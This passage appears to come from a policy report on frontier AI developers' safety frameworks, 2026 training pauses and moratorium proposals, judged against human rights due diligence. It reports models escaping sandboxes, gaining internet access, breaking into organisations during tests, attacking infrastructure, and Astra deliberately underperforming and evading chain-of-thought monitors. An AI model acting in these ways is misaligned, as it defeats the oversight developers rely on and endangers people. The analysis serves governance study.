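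The next step is to set capability thresholds, and nine of the twelve companies have thresholds of some kind. OpenAI has two for each danger, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without human intervention. For the High threshold, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline that keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed.

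Then the developer tests the model. OpenAI runs automated tests first and may add slower ones, such as laboratory studies or attacks by experts. It tests a version that almost never refuses, because a determined criminal may find a way around refusals, and it treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities. Only seven of the twelve companies commit to drawing out a model's full abilities, which is hard to do. In 2024, Anthropic admitted in the public history of its policy that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and counting the best attempt (Anthropic, 2026). A model that solves a problem one time in five has an almost 90% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

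If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. OpenAI can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts, or giving access only to people it trusts. To guard against a misaligned model, it can show that the model cannot act alone for long, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch it, or that it lacks the access to do damage. All twelve companies promise safeguards on the use of their models, and eleven promise to protect the weights from theft.

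The final step is to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. METR found conditions for stopping a release in nine of the twelve companies' frameworks and for stopping development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for release. That is a serious gap if the danger is loss of control, because a model can escape its developer's control before it is released. All twelve companies also have procedures for revising their frameworks.

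### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

**OpenAI** defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks risks in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends what to do, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

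OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. This is a strong rule, but OpenAI sets that standard itself.

OpenAI's safety framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom but not prevent it. If four companies each stay only slightly safer than a fifth, the fifth still determines roughly how safe all of them are.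 Under the UN Guiding Principles, a rival's recklessness does not reduce a company's responsibility.

The Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals' models when it makes ordinary judgements about whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much those models influenced the decision, so competitors' behaviour could affect a release without anyone invoking the formal exception.

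**Anthropic** organised its earlier policy around capability thresholds and required safeguards. Version 2.2, the one METR compared, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and automated AI research, while Anthropic kept cyber operations under review. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes risk reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models, and a roadmap of goals for its safety work. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes industry-wide recommendations and an appendix on competitors.

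The new design improves on testing one model at a time, which can miss the total risk a company creates, and its published estimate gives outsiders something to challenge. But its commitment to pausing is weaker. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version required Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company dropped that pledge in the rewrite, so reaching the highest level no longer automatically leads to a halt. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but any company is free to do so.

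Oversight has become somewhat stronger. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from Anthropic's management and can appoint directors. Since 29 April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic has needed its approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. These powers give the trust better information but do not let it veto a release.

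**Google DeepMind** calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable route. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated machine learning research. There are also levels for misalignment, so the framework as written covers more routes to catastrophe than OpenAI's does.

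Before a model that reaches one of these levels can be released, an internal governance body must approve its safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. METR counts Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for stopping both release and development. However, the company made a broad exception in the February 2025 version of its framework, writing that it might adopt some protections only if other developers adopted similar ones. This is reasonable for protections against theft, because securing one model does little good if an equally dangerous one is easy to steal elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each uncontrolled system adds its own danger.

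### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI had to apply its highest risk level, Critical, for the first time in the summer of 2026. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if, again without human guidance, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

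On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. OpenAI was right not to wait for certainty, because a model this good at hacking could do damage before the final tests were run.

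Under the new rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent can still run many commands in that hour. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

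OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, and the evidence in its *Path to Astra* (2026) is fairly convincing. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while working through it. When experts tried Astra on a well-protected browser, it built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

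The evidence about the safeguards is encouraging but easier to overread:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of about 83%. OpenAI therefore also relies on filters and account monitoring.
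- In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, whereas Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but never seeing an event does not prove that it cannot happen. Even 100 clean runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and released Astra on 3 September. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing code to prove that a flaw can be exploited. A small group of testers received the full cyber abilities first, and OpenAI planned to give access to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might also block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

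On the same day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI relies partly on this reasoning to monitor Astra. When testers told Astra to score badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it, and it could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. In both cases Astra was following testers' instructions, and it broke fewer security rules overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But capability thresholds depend on accurate test results, so a model that can hide its ability weakens the first steps of the framework as well as the last.

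Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it classified Astra under the 2025 definition. It did delay and restrict some of the work, including a large training run that it restarted on 28 August. It also described the two dangers that safeguards for a Critical model had to cover, misuse and unauthorised action by the model, and that description could count as the missing standard.

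The order of events is still a concern because OpenAI had already restarted the training run and judged the safeguards adequate when it declared that Astra had reached the level that triggers a halt. The company was deciding what counted as safe enough while it prepared the product for sale. If it had published a standard a year earlier, with minimum results for each safeguard, adjusting that standard to suit the model would have been much harder.

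OpenAI has since added some detail. On 29 September it published practices for the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, such as keeping records that an agent cannot alter and automatically pausing a run after a serious alert. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Separating them makes sense because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any release.

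### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

A different difficulty arose in 2026, when Anthropic changed a threshold that its models were approaching. Version 2.2 of its policy had two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. It reached the second if it could substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the first level.

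After the rewrite, the higher threshold covered new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic revised it on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later, the company published a system card reporting its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons.

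Both findings can be true, since a skilled group might get a great deal of help with a known pathogen and none with inventing a worse one. But help for well-resourced attackers sounds close to what Anthropic had worried about in the second level of its 2025 policy, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the model fell below the old threshold or Anthropic had moved the threshold. Developers need to be able to correct a badly worded threshold, but when they do so shortly before announcing a result, they should report how the model performs under both the old and new wording.

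A similar problem affects Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This was sensible given the doubt, since the report gives outsiders the reasoning they would need if the company was wrong.

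### The frameworks as human rights due diligence

The column on the right below relies mainly on OpenAI's framework, which covers more of these matters than METR's list of common elements does.

| | Human rights due diligence | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Harms considered | Harm to any human right, starting with the most severe if the company cannot address everything at once | A few kinds of catastrophe. OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
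| Who is consulted | People who might suffer the harm, or credible representatives | Technical experts, industry bodies and governments |
| Tracking of safeguards | Whether people are safer in practice, including what they report themselves | How often testers get past the safeguards, how quickly staff repair gaps, and what monitoring finds |
| Disclosure | Information that affected people can use, with formal reports on severe risks | Test results and reasons for major releases, sometimes shortened to protect safety or trade secrets |
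| Remedy | Expected from a company that caused or contributed to the harm | Not among METR's nine common elements, and absent from OpenAI's framework |

The frameworks are much better at the technical part than a general duty to investigate severe risks. Under such a duty, a company might only have written a paragraph about cybersecurity in its annual report, whereas OpenAI's staff found a way to test whether a model can break into a hardened browser.

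The differences in the first row follow partly from the frameworks' purpose. An attack that killed 900 people and did little economic damage would fall below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although it would plainly be severe under the Guiding Principles. OpenAI deliberately sets a high threshold so that the worst dangers get enough attention, and says its other safety work covers lesser ones. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A company can reasonably have a special procedure for the largest disasters as long as somebody is responsible for managing the rest.

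A more serious omission is that OpenAI does not commit to asking the people who would bear the risk how much of it they would accept, or whether the benefits are worth it to them. It may ask biologists and government officials whether a danger is plausible. Technical experts can estimate how many attacks a filter will miss, but Türk's objection to companies deciding alone which risks the world must accept still applies to the risk from those attacks.

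The frameworks hardly consider how safeguards can affect people's rights. To limit access to trusted users, a company may check users' identities, which shuts out people without the right documents. Monitoring can expose private conversations. If a safeguard makes Astra refuse to help a hospital find the flaw that criminals are using against it, patients may suffer. A developer should track these effects along with the number of attacks its safeguards prevent, and change any safeguard that does more harm than good.

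OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected breach of its safety framework, such as a skipped test, and Anthropic expanded its own reporting channels for staff in 2026. These channels may help prevent a disaster, but OpenAI's framework provides no contact for somebody seeking a remedy after losing their savings in an attack.

OpenAI's framework does not mention human rights. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should have a public human rights policy approved at its most senior level, and that policy would be the obvious place to connect human rights and catastrophic risk. A developer that believes its products could contribute to extinction should say so in the policy and name the person responsible for the risk. It should also make the safety framework part of its due diligence, as Türk requested.

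### Ratings, criticisms and replies

Outside assessors have rated the frameworks poorly. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%. The researchers found that hardly any company set numerical limits on acceptable risk or stated clearly which AI abilities would make it stop development.

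Some of that criticism is too harsh, because a company that refuses to invent a numerical limit for extinction risk may be more honest than one that publishes a precise figure with no basis. However, a company can specify which test result would stop a training run without estimating a probability, and there seems to be no good excuse for failing to do so.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, also published ratings in December 2025. It asked independent experts to grade eight companies on 35 indicators, which covered much more than the frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C, but no company scored above a D for existential safety. The grades depend heavily on what a company discloses, so a careful company that disclosed little would score badly. Google DeepMind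 made a related objection to ratings published in July 2025, saying that its safety work extended well beyond what they captured.

In 2025 AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's clearer structure, but objected that OpenAI generally did not specify how certain it had to be that a safeguard worked. The Astra release supports this objection, because "sufficiently minimize" could describe a refusal rate of 91.5% or 99.99%.

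OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers tracked in its Preparedness Framework, arguing that it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm and needed a broader response from society. The blogger thezvi rejected these reasons in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In May 2026, OpenAI included harmful manipulation and loss of control in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements. The change is welcome, but OpenAI (2026) still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Readers now need both documents to find out which dangers the company considers.

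In February 2026, OpenAI treated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model rated High in cybersecurity could also act on its own over long periods, which it believed this one could not.

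The text supports both sides to some extent. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the danger, but its list of safeguards requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use without repeating that condition. The Midas Project's reading is more natural if the list is read alone. A framework should settle such a basic question before a release, and a company that finds an ambiguity should follow the stricter reading until it has corrected the text.

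OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed that all developers share limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Under their proposal, companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a limit. Shared limits would make it harder for a company to move its own threshold and would reduce the disadvantage of being more careful than a rival. Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce the limits.

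They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely next words or word fragments. Perplexity is a general measure and takes little computing power to calculate, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that it does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also does not measure whether a model would help someone make a virus. OpenAI has published its models' scores to encourage a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

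## When a company should delay, pause or stop

A safety framework may require a developer to halt once a model crosses a capability threshold, but the developer can have good reason to stop earlier, or in a situation the framework does not cover. Those cases still fall under the more general rule in the UN Guiding Principles that a company should stop or prevent harm it causes or contributes to.

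The rule requires a company to end the harm, but not necessarily the activity. The textile factory could keep weaving, but its dye line had to stay closed until the treatment plant worked. Likewise, a developer can continue any work whose dangers it can control, but should halt the rest. If the safeguards are only late, it is enough to delay the work until they are ready. If a fault appears during the work, the developer should pause until it has repaired the fault and tested the repair. If it has no realistic prospect of making a model safe, it should abandon the model.

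No company could make amends after extinction, so a developer should show that its safeguards are adequate before it starts work that carries this risk, rather than continuing until someone else proves them inadequate.

### Training, internal use and release

A developer makes at least three separate decisions about a model: whether to train it, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it. Halting one of these activities does little to reduce the dangers of the others.

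A developer that doubts its containment should pause reinforcement learning first. During this part of training, the model attempts tasks, often by running code, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. A model can escape at this stage, long before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Pretraining comes earlier, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and acquires most of its general knowledge. The immediate danger is small then because the model does not yet carry out tasks, although thieves could steal the weights. Delaying pretraining also gives safety staff more time before a more capable model exists.

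Once staff start using a model, they may connect it to the company's code and computers, or let it work on its own successor. A misaligned model could then do great damage even if it had no customers, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

Releasing a model gives millions of people access to it, including a few who want to hurt others. Withholding the model keeps it away from them, but it could still escape from the developer's own network. Halting training does not reduce the risk from models already on sale. A company that announces a pause should say whether it has halted release, training or both.

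### The lives AI could save

The most appealing reason to continue developing AI is that it could save lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived.

A company's good works do not offset its failure to respect rights if it could have done them without the harm. A factory could build a school without putting lead in the river, so the school does not excuse the pollution. But a medicine's benefits and dangers come from the same pill, and regulators approve medicines that kill a few patients if they save many more. If the benefits of AI were as inseparable from its dangers, those benefits would count in judging whether the risk was proportionate.

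The medical benefits of AI can often be separated from its extinction risk. A developer can offer a model to selected medical laboratories while withholding it from the public, and biologists can keep using the models they already have. Nobody can opt out of the risk of extinction, whereas patients can refuse a medicine, and those who take it hope to benefit themselves.

It helps to estimate what a delay would cost. Suppose AI will eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, and that postponing the next model by six weeks postpones all of this by six weeks:

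lives lost to the delay = 10 million × 6/52 ≈ 1.15 million

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the delay prevents more deaths on average than it causes if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 7,100. A ten-year halt would cause 100 million deaths, so it would have to lower the probability by more than 1.2 percentage points.

The estimate for six weeks is probably far too high, because a cure also needs laboratory work, clinical trials and factories, and work on these continues when a company postpones a training run. Short delays therefore seem to do little harm. A ten-year halt is much harder to justify. About half the researchers in the largest surveys put the risk well above 1.2%, but a halt reduces it only if people use the time to make AI safer.

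The calculation also counts a late cure and a deadly product as the same kind of wrong. People who die while waiting for a cure may have a claim against their government, which should act against disease, but the company that postponed its model did not kill them. A company does infringe the right to life if its model helps to kill people. The responsibility to respect rights is mainly a responsibility to avoid harm, so a developer needs a stronger reason to impose a danger than to postpone a benefit.

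### The less careful rival

Developers also argue that if they stop, somebody worse will take the lead. Amodei writes that not building AI may simply hand it to authoritarian powers. The argument deserves a serious answer, because a company that stopped alone might only change who built the most capable model.

However, the argument works only if the careful company's model replaces the rival's. Suppose the careful company's model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the rival's has a 3% chance. If only one of them will ever exist, the careful company should build it. If the rival builds its model anyway, the combined risk is

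1 − (0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 4%

and the careful company has made matters worse. To make up for the danger it adds, it would have to bring the rival's risk down from 3% to about 2%, through its example, its research or its influence on the law.

Amodei believes that Anthropic has this kind of influence, and calls the strategy a race to the top. As thezvi recounts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks recruits who were attracted by a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. Thezvi likes the story but thinks that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by competing at the frontier. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

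This last point weakens the case for keeping the lead whatever the consequences. A lead is valuable for safety mainly because it gives a company time to slow down. A developer six months ahead can take three months to repair its safeguards and still be ahead, but its lead doesn't improve safety if it never slows down for fear of losing it.

A company's responsibility does not depend on what its rivals do, even when it is in fact the more careful one. A competitor's willingness to carry passengers with no lifeboats does not excuse a ferry owner who carries them with too few. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should consider whether leaving would make things worse before it ends a relationship with another party that causes harm. The Principles make no such allowance for harm the company itself would cause.

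A developer should include its rivals' conduct in its risk assessment, because that conduct can affect what its decision achieves. But a rival's carelessness alone should not lower the standard for stopping. If it did, hardly any developer would have to stop, because nearly all can name a competitor they consider worse.

Governments use a version of the same argument about other countries. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, reject the claim that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. They are right to object when governments cite competition as a reason to have no rules, though a government that fears a hostile state's AI is also thinking about its citizens' safety. That fear is a better reason for both countries to accept verified limits than for one of them to develop AI as fast as it can.

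A company that says it continues developing advanced AI only because of its rivals should be willing to say what conditions would lead it to stop, and to help create those conditions.

### What developers halted in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes competition an accepted reason not to pause, so a pause is least likely when the race is closest, which is when staff are under the most pressure to cut corners.

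By August, both Anthropic and OpenAI were halting work. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its frontier training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributes the pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and adds that the company moved resources to safety. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning for models intended for release.

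Anthropic followed on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It wrote in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A model practises tasks in these environments during reinforcement learning, so Anthropic was pausing the stage at which the model can act.

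OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it halted reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the teams found that agents could escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed on 1 October.

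This pause was well designed in several respects. It covered the activities that had become dangerous, and OpenAI tested its repairs by attacking them before relying on them. But OpenAI alone decided when the repairs were good enough, and eleven days is a short time to find and fix several previously unknown ways out.

During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a model it had already paid to train is strong evidence that OpenAI can put safety before sales. The stated reason is less reassuring, because a more capable model does more damage when it exceeds its instructions, so higher capability is a reason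 to tolerate less unauthorised behaviour. The decision also applied only to release, and three days later OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models.

Anthropic took the broadest step on 30 November. It had already moved the pretraining of its next model from November to at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also paused the general release of new frontier models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that it had postponed the full internal deployment of one. Amodei wrote that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard and that no incident had prompted the training delay. He promised to extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January.

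Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to safety work and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. With so many to fix, it probably needed the extra weeks badly.

Six weeks is a substantial delay by the industry's standards. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei notes that American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On those figures, Anthropic's delay used up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, so a company can pause for this long without losing that lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a company that pauses for six weeks now gives up as much progress as it would have in 12 weeks then,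 but its safety staff get only half as much time to work.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop later ones. This limits how often models can build on each other's improvements to at most 26 times a year. Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which would reduce the limit to between four and six. A 14-day wait makes little difference while a frontier model takes months to build, but it would matter if AI shortened the work to a few days. Staff can keep using older models during the wait, so it slows recursive self-improvement without stopping it.

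UNN attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors, who want new models quickly. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record. Yet the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence of what investors want, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company's share price falls as soon as it acts cautiously.

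By November, Anthropic had voluntarily done much of what it had stopped promising in February. The delay may well protect people, but a promise would also have given them something to rely on before the company decided whether a pause suited its plans.

### Slowing down together

A developer can delay only its own models, so developers have far more influence over the pace of AI when several cooperate than when one acts alone.

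Employees took the first large step in July 2026, when more than 1,100 people at the leading companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies were moving towards automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political means of controlling the pace of AI development. They wanted to be able to slow down in future but did not call for an immediate halt. El Patagónico's *Más de 1.100 expertos en IA reclaman poner límites a su desarrollo* counts 550 signatories at Anthropic, 369 at OpenAI, 202 at Google and 73 at Meta, but none at Elon Musk's SpaceXAI when the letter appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the letter as companies.

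Staff have leverage over their employers because developers compete fiercely for the few people who can train frontier models, but they have less leverage over a foreign government. Fortune (2026) noted the long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage, and reported that some experts favor addressing this with an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, in which each side accepts limits and can check that the other complies.

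Six weeks later, Amodei published his September essay, which proposed outside evaluators, coordination among companies, and agreements with authoritarian governments. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three possible agreements with those governments, from easiest to hardest: banning a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body; and limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement.

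Amodei would link the pace of development to evidence of safety, as NDTV Profit explains in *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Once a model reached a defined threshold, its developer would have to show that it had specific safety properties before training it further or deploying it. This is better than a fixed-length pause, because a company can wait three months without learning anything. It would work only if the companies agreed beforehand on what evidence was needed and someone outside them judged it.

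Other chief executives replied quickly. The four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported Amodei. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three companies had been in talks and were working on an industry standards body.

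Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This is partly true of dangers to the customer. A company whose chatbot deletes users' files will lose customers. But markets are poor at preventing harm to people who didn't buy the product. An engineered epidemic would kill them too, and customers may see no reason to stop buying the product before one happens.

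The halts that followed in September and November were decisions by individual companies about their own models. They show that developers can slow down without an agreement, but they did not require any competitor to do the same.

### Limits from competition law

An agreement between companies to slow down may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a coordinated slowdown could fall under that ban, and that the exemption for joint research gives only partial protection. A lawsuit soon accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

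Competition lawyers disagree about how serious a legal problem an agreement to slow down would be. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the companies have made their legal position harder to defend by talking about a slowdown, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He says they could have emphasised common safety protocols and treated any delay as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the US Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful.

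Bergmayer's distinction suggests how companies could design an agreement. If five developers promise not to release anything before March, they have restricted output, and their models may be no safer by then. If they instead agree that each may release its model once it passes a containment test, the best-prepared company can release first. The second agreement is easier to defend in court and gives each company a reason to solve the containment problem.

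A common standard can also limit safety. Car makers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts agreed not to do better than the law required, and European regulators fined them about $1 billion for it. AI developers should therefore agree on minimum safeguards and leave every company free to exceed them.

Anthropic wanted a limited exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption could help large companies keep out smaller ones. It is less warranted for a narrow exemption that covers safety tests, with officials present and minutes made public.

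OpenAI's Chris Lehane says AI companies don't need an exemption from competition law to cooperate on safety, and Sam Altman has said much the same. If they are right, competition law is a poor excuse for putting off that cooperation. In any case, the ban on agreements between rivals doesn't prevent a company from deciding alone to delay its own model.

### The call for a global moratorium

On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate worldwide halt to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI. They define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. The count comes from the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, and Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) contains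 the statement.

The signatories argue that developers have now admitted that AI is advancing faster than the safeguards, but go back to accelerating development after each warning. They say a few private companies cannot decide "what level of danger the public should accept". They mention the existential threat alongside harms that are already happening, including fraud, surveillance, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth.

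Governments should impose the moratorium and negotiate a binding agreement. Companies should stop at once and cooperate with regulators, and investors should suspend financing and press the companies they own to comply. The signatories would lift the moratorium only when five conditions were met:

- Independent assessors certify models before release against international safety and human rights standards, including effective means of containment and shutdown.
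- Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, as well as serious incidents, known risks and failed tests.
- The law requires continuing human rights and environmental due diligence, with civil and criminal liability for companies and executives.
- Governments prohibit abilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment.
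- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The argument that careless competitors would take the lead would not apply to a moratorium that everyone obeyed. OpenAI's 11-day pause also gives some support to the signatories' complaint that companies soon return to business as usual. That complaint is less fair to Anthropic, whose later delay the signatories could not have known about.

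The main weakness is the scope. A halt to deployment would withdraw models that hospitals and schools already use, including some whose dangers their developers can control. The broad definition also leaves unclear which models could stay. Governments could take years to agree on international standards and criminal liability. A halt to training more capable models would be easier to justify, because people could keep using the tools they have while governments worked on the rest.

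Amodei rejected a general halt in his November essay, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also rejects comparing AI to a dice throw with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. He is surely right that they can, but the same point supports stopping wherever nobody yet knows how to make the odds good enough.

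The American government opposes even a slowdown. Donald Trump has called the safety concerns a "hoax", according to Business Today, and has attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to limit AI. A moratorium without the United States would leave out the country where most leading developers work.

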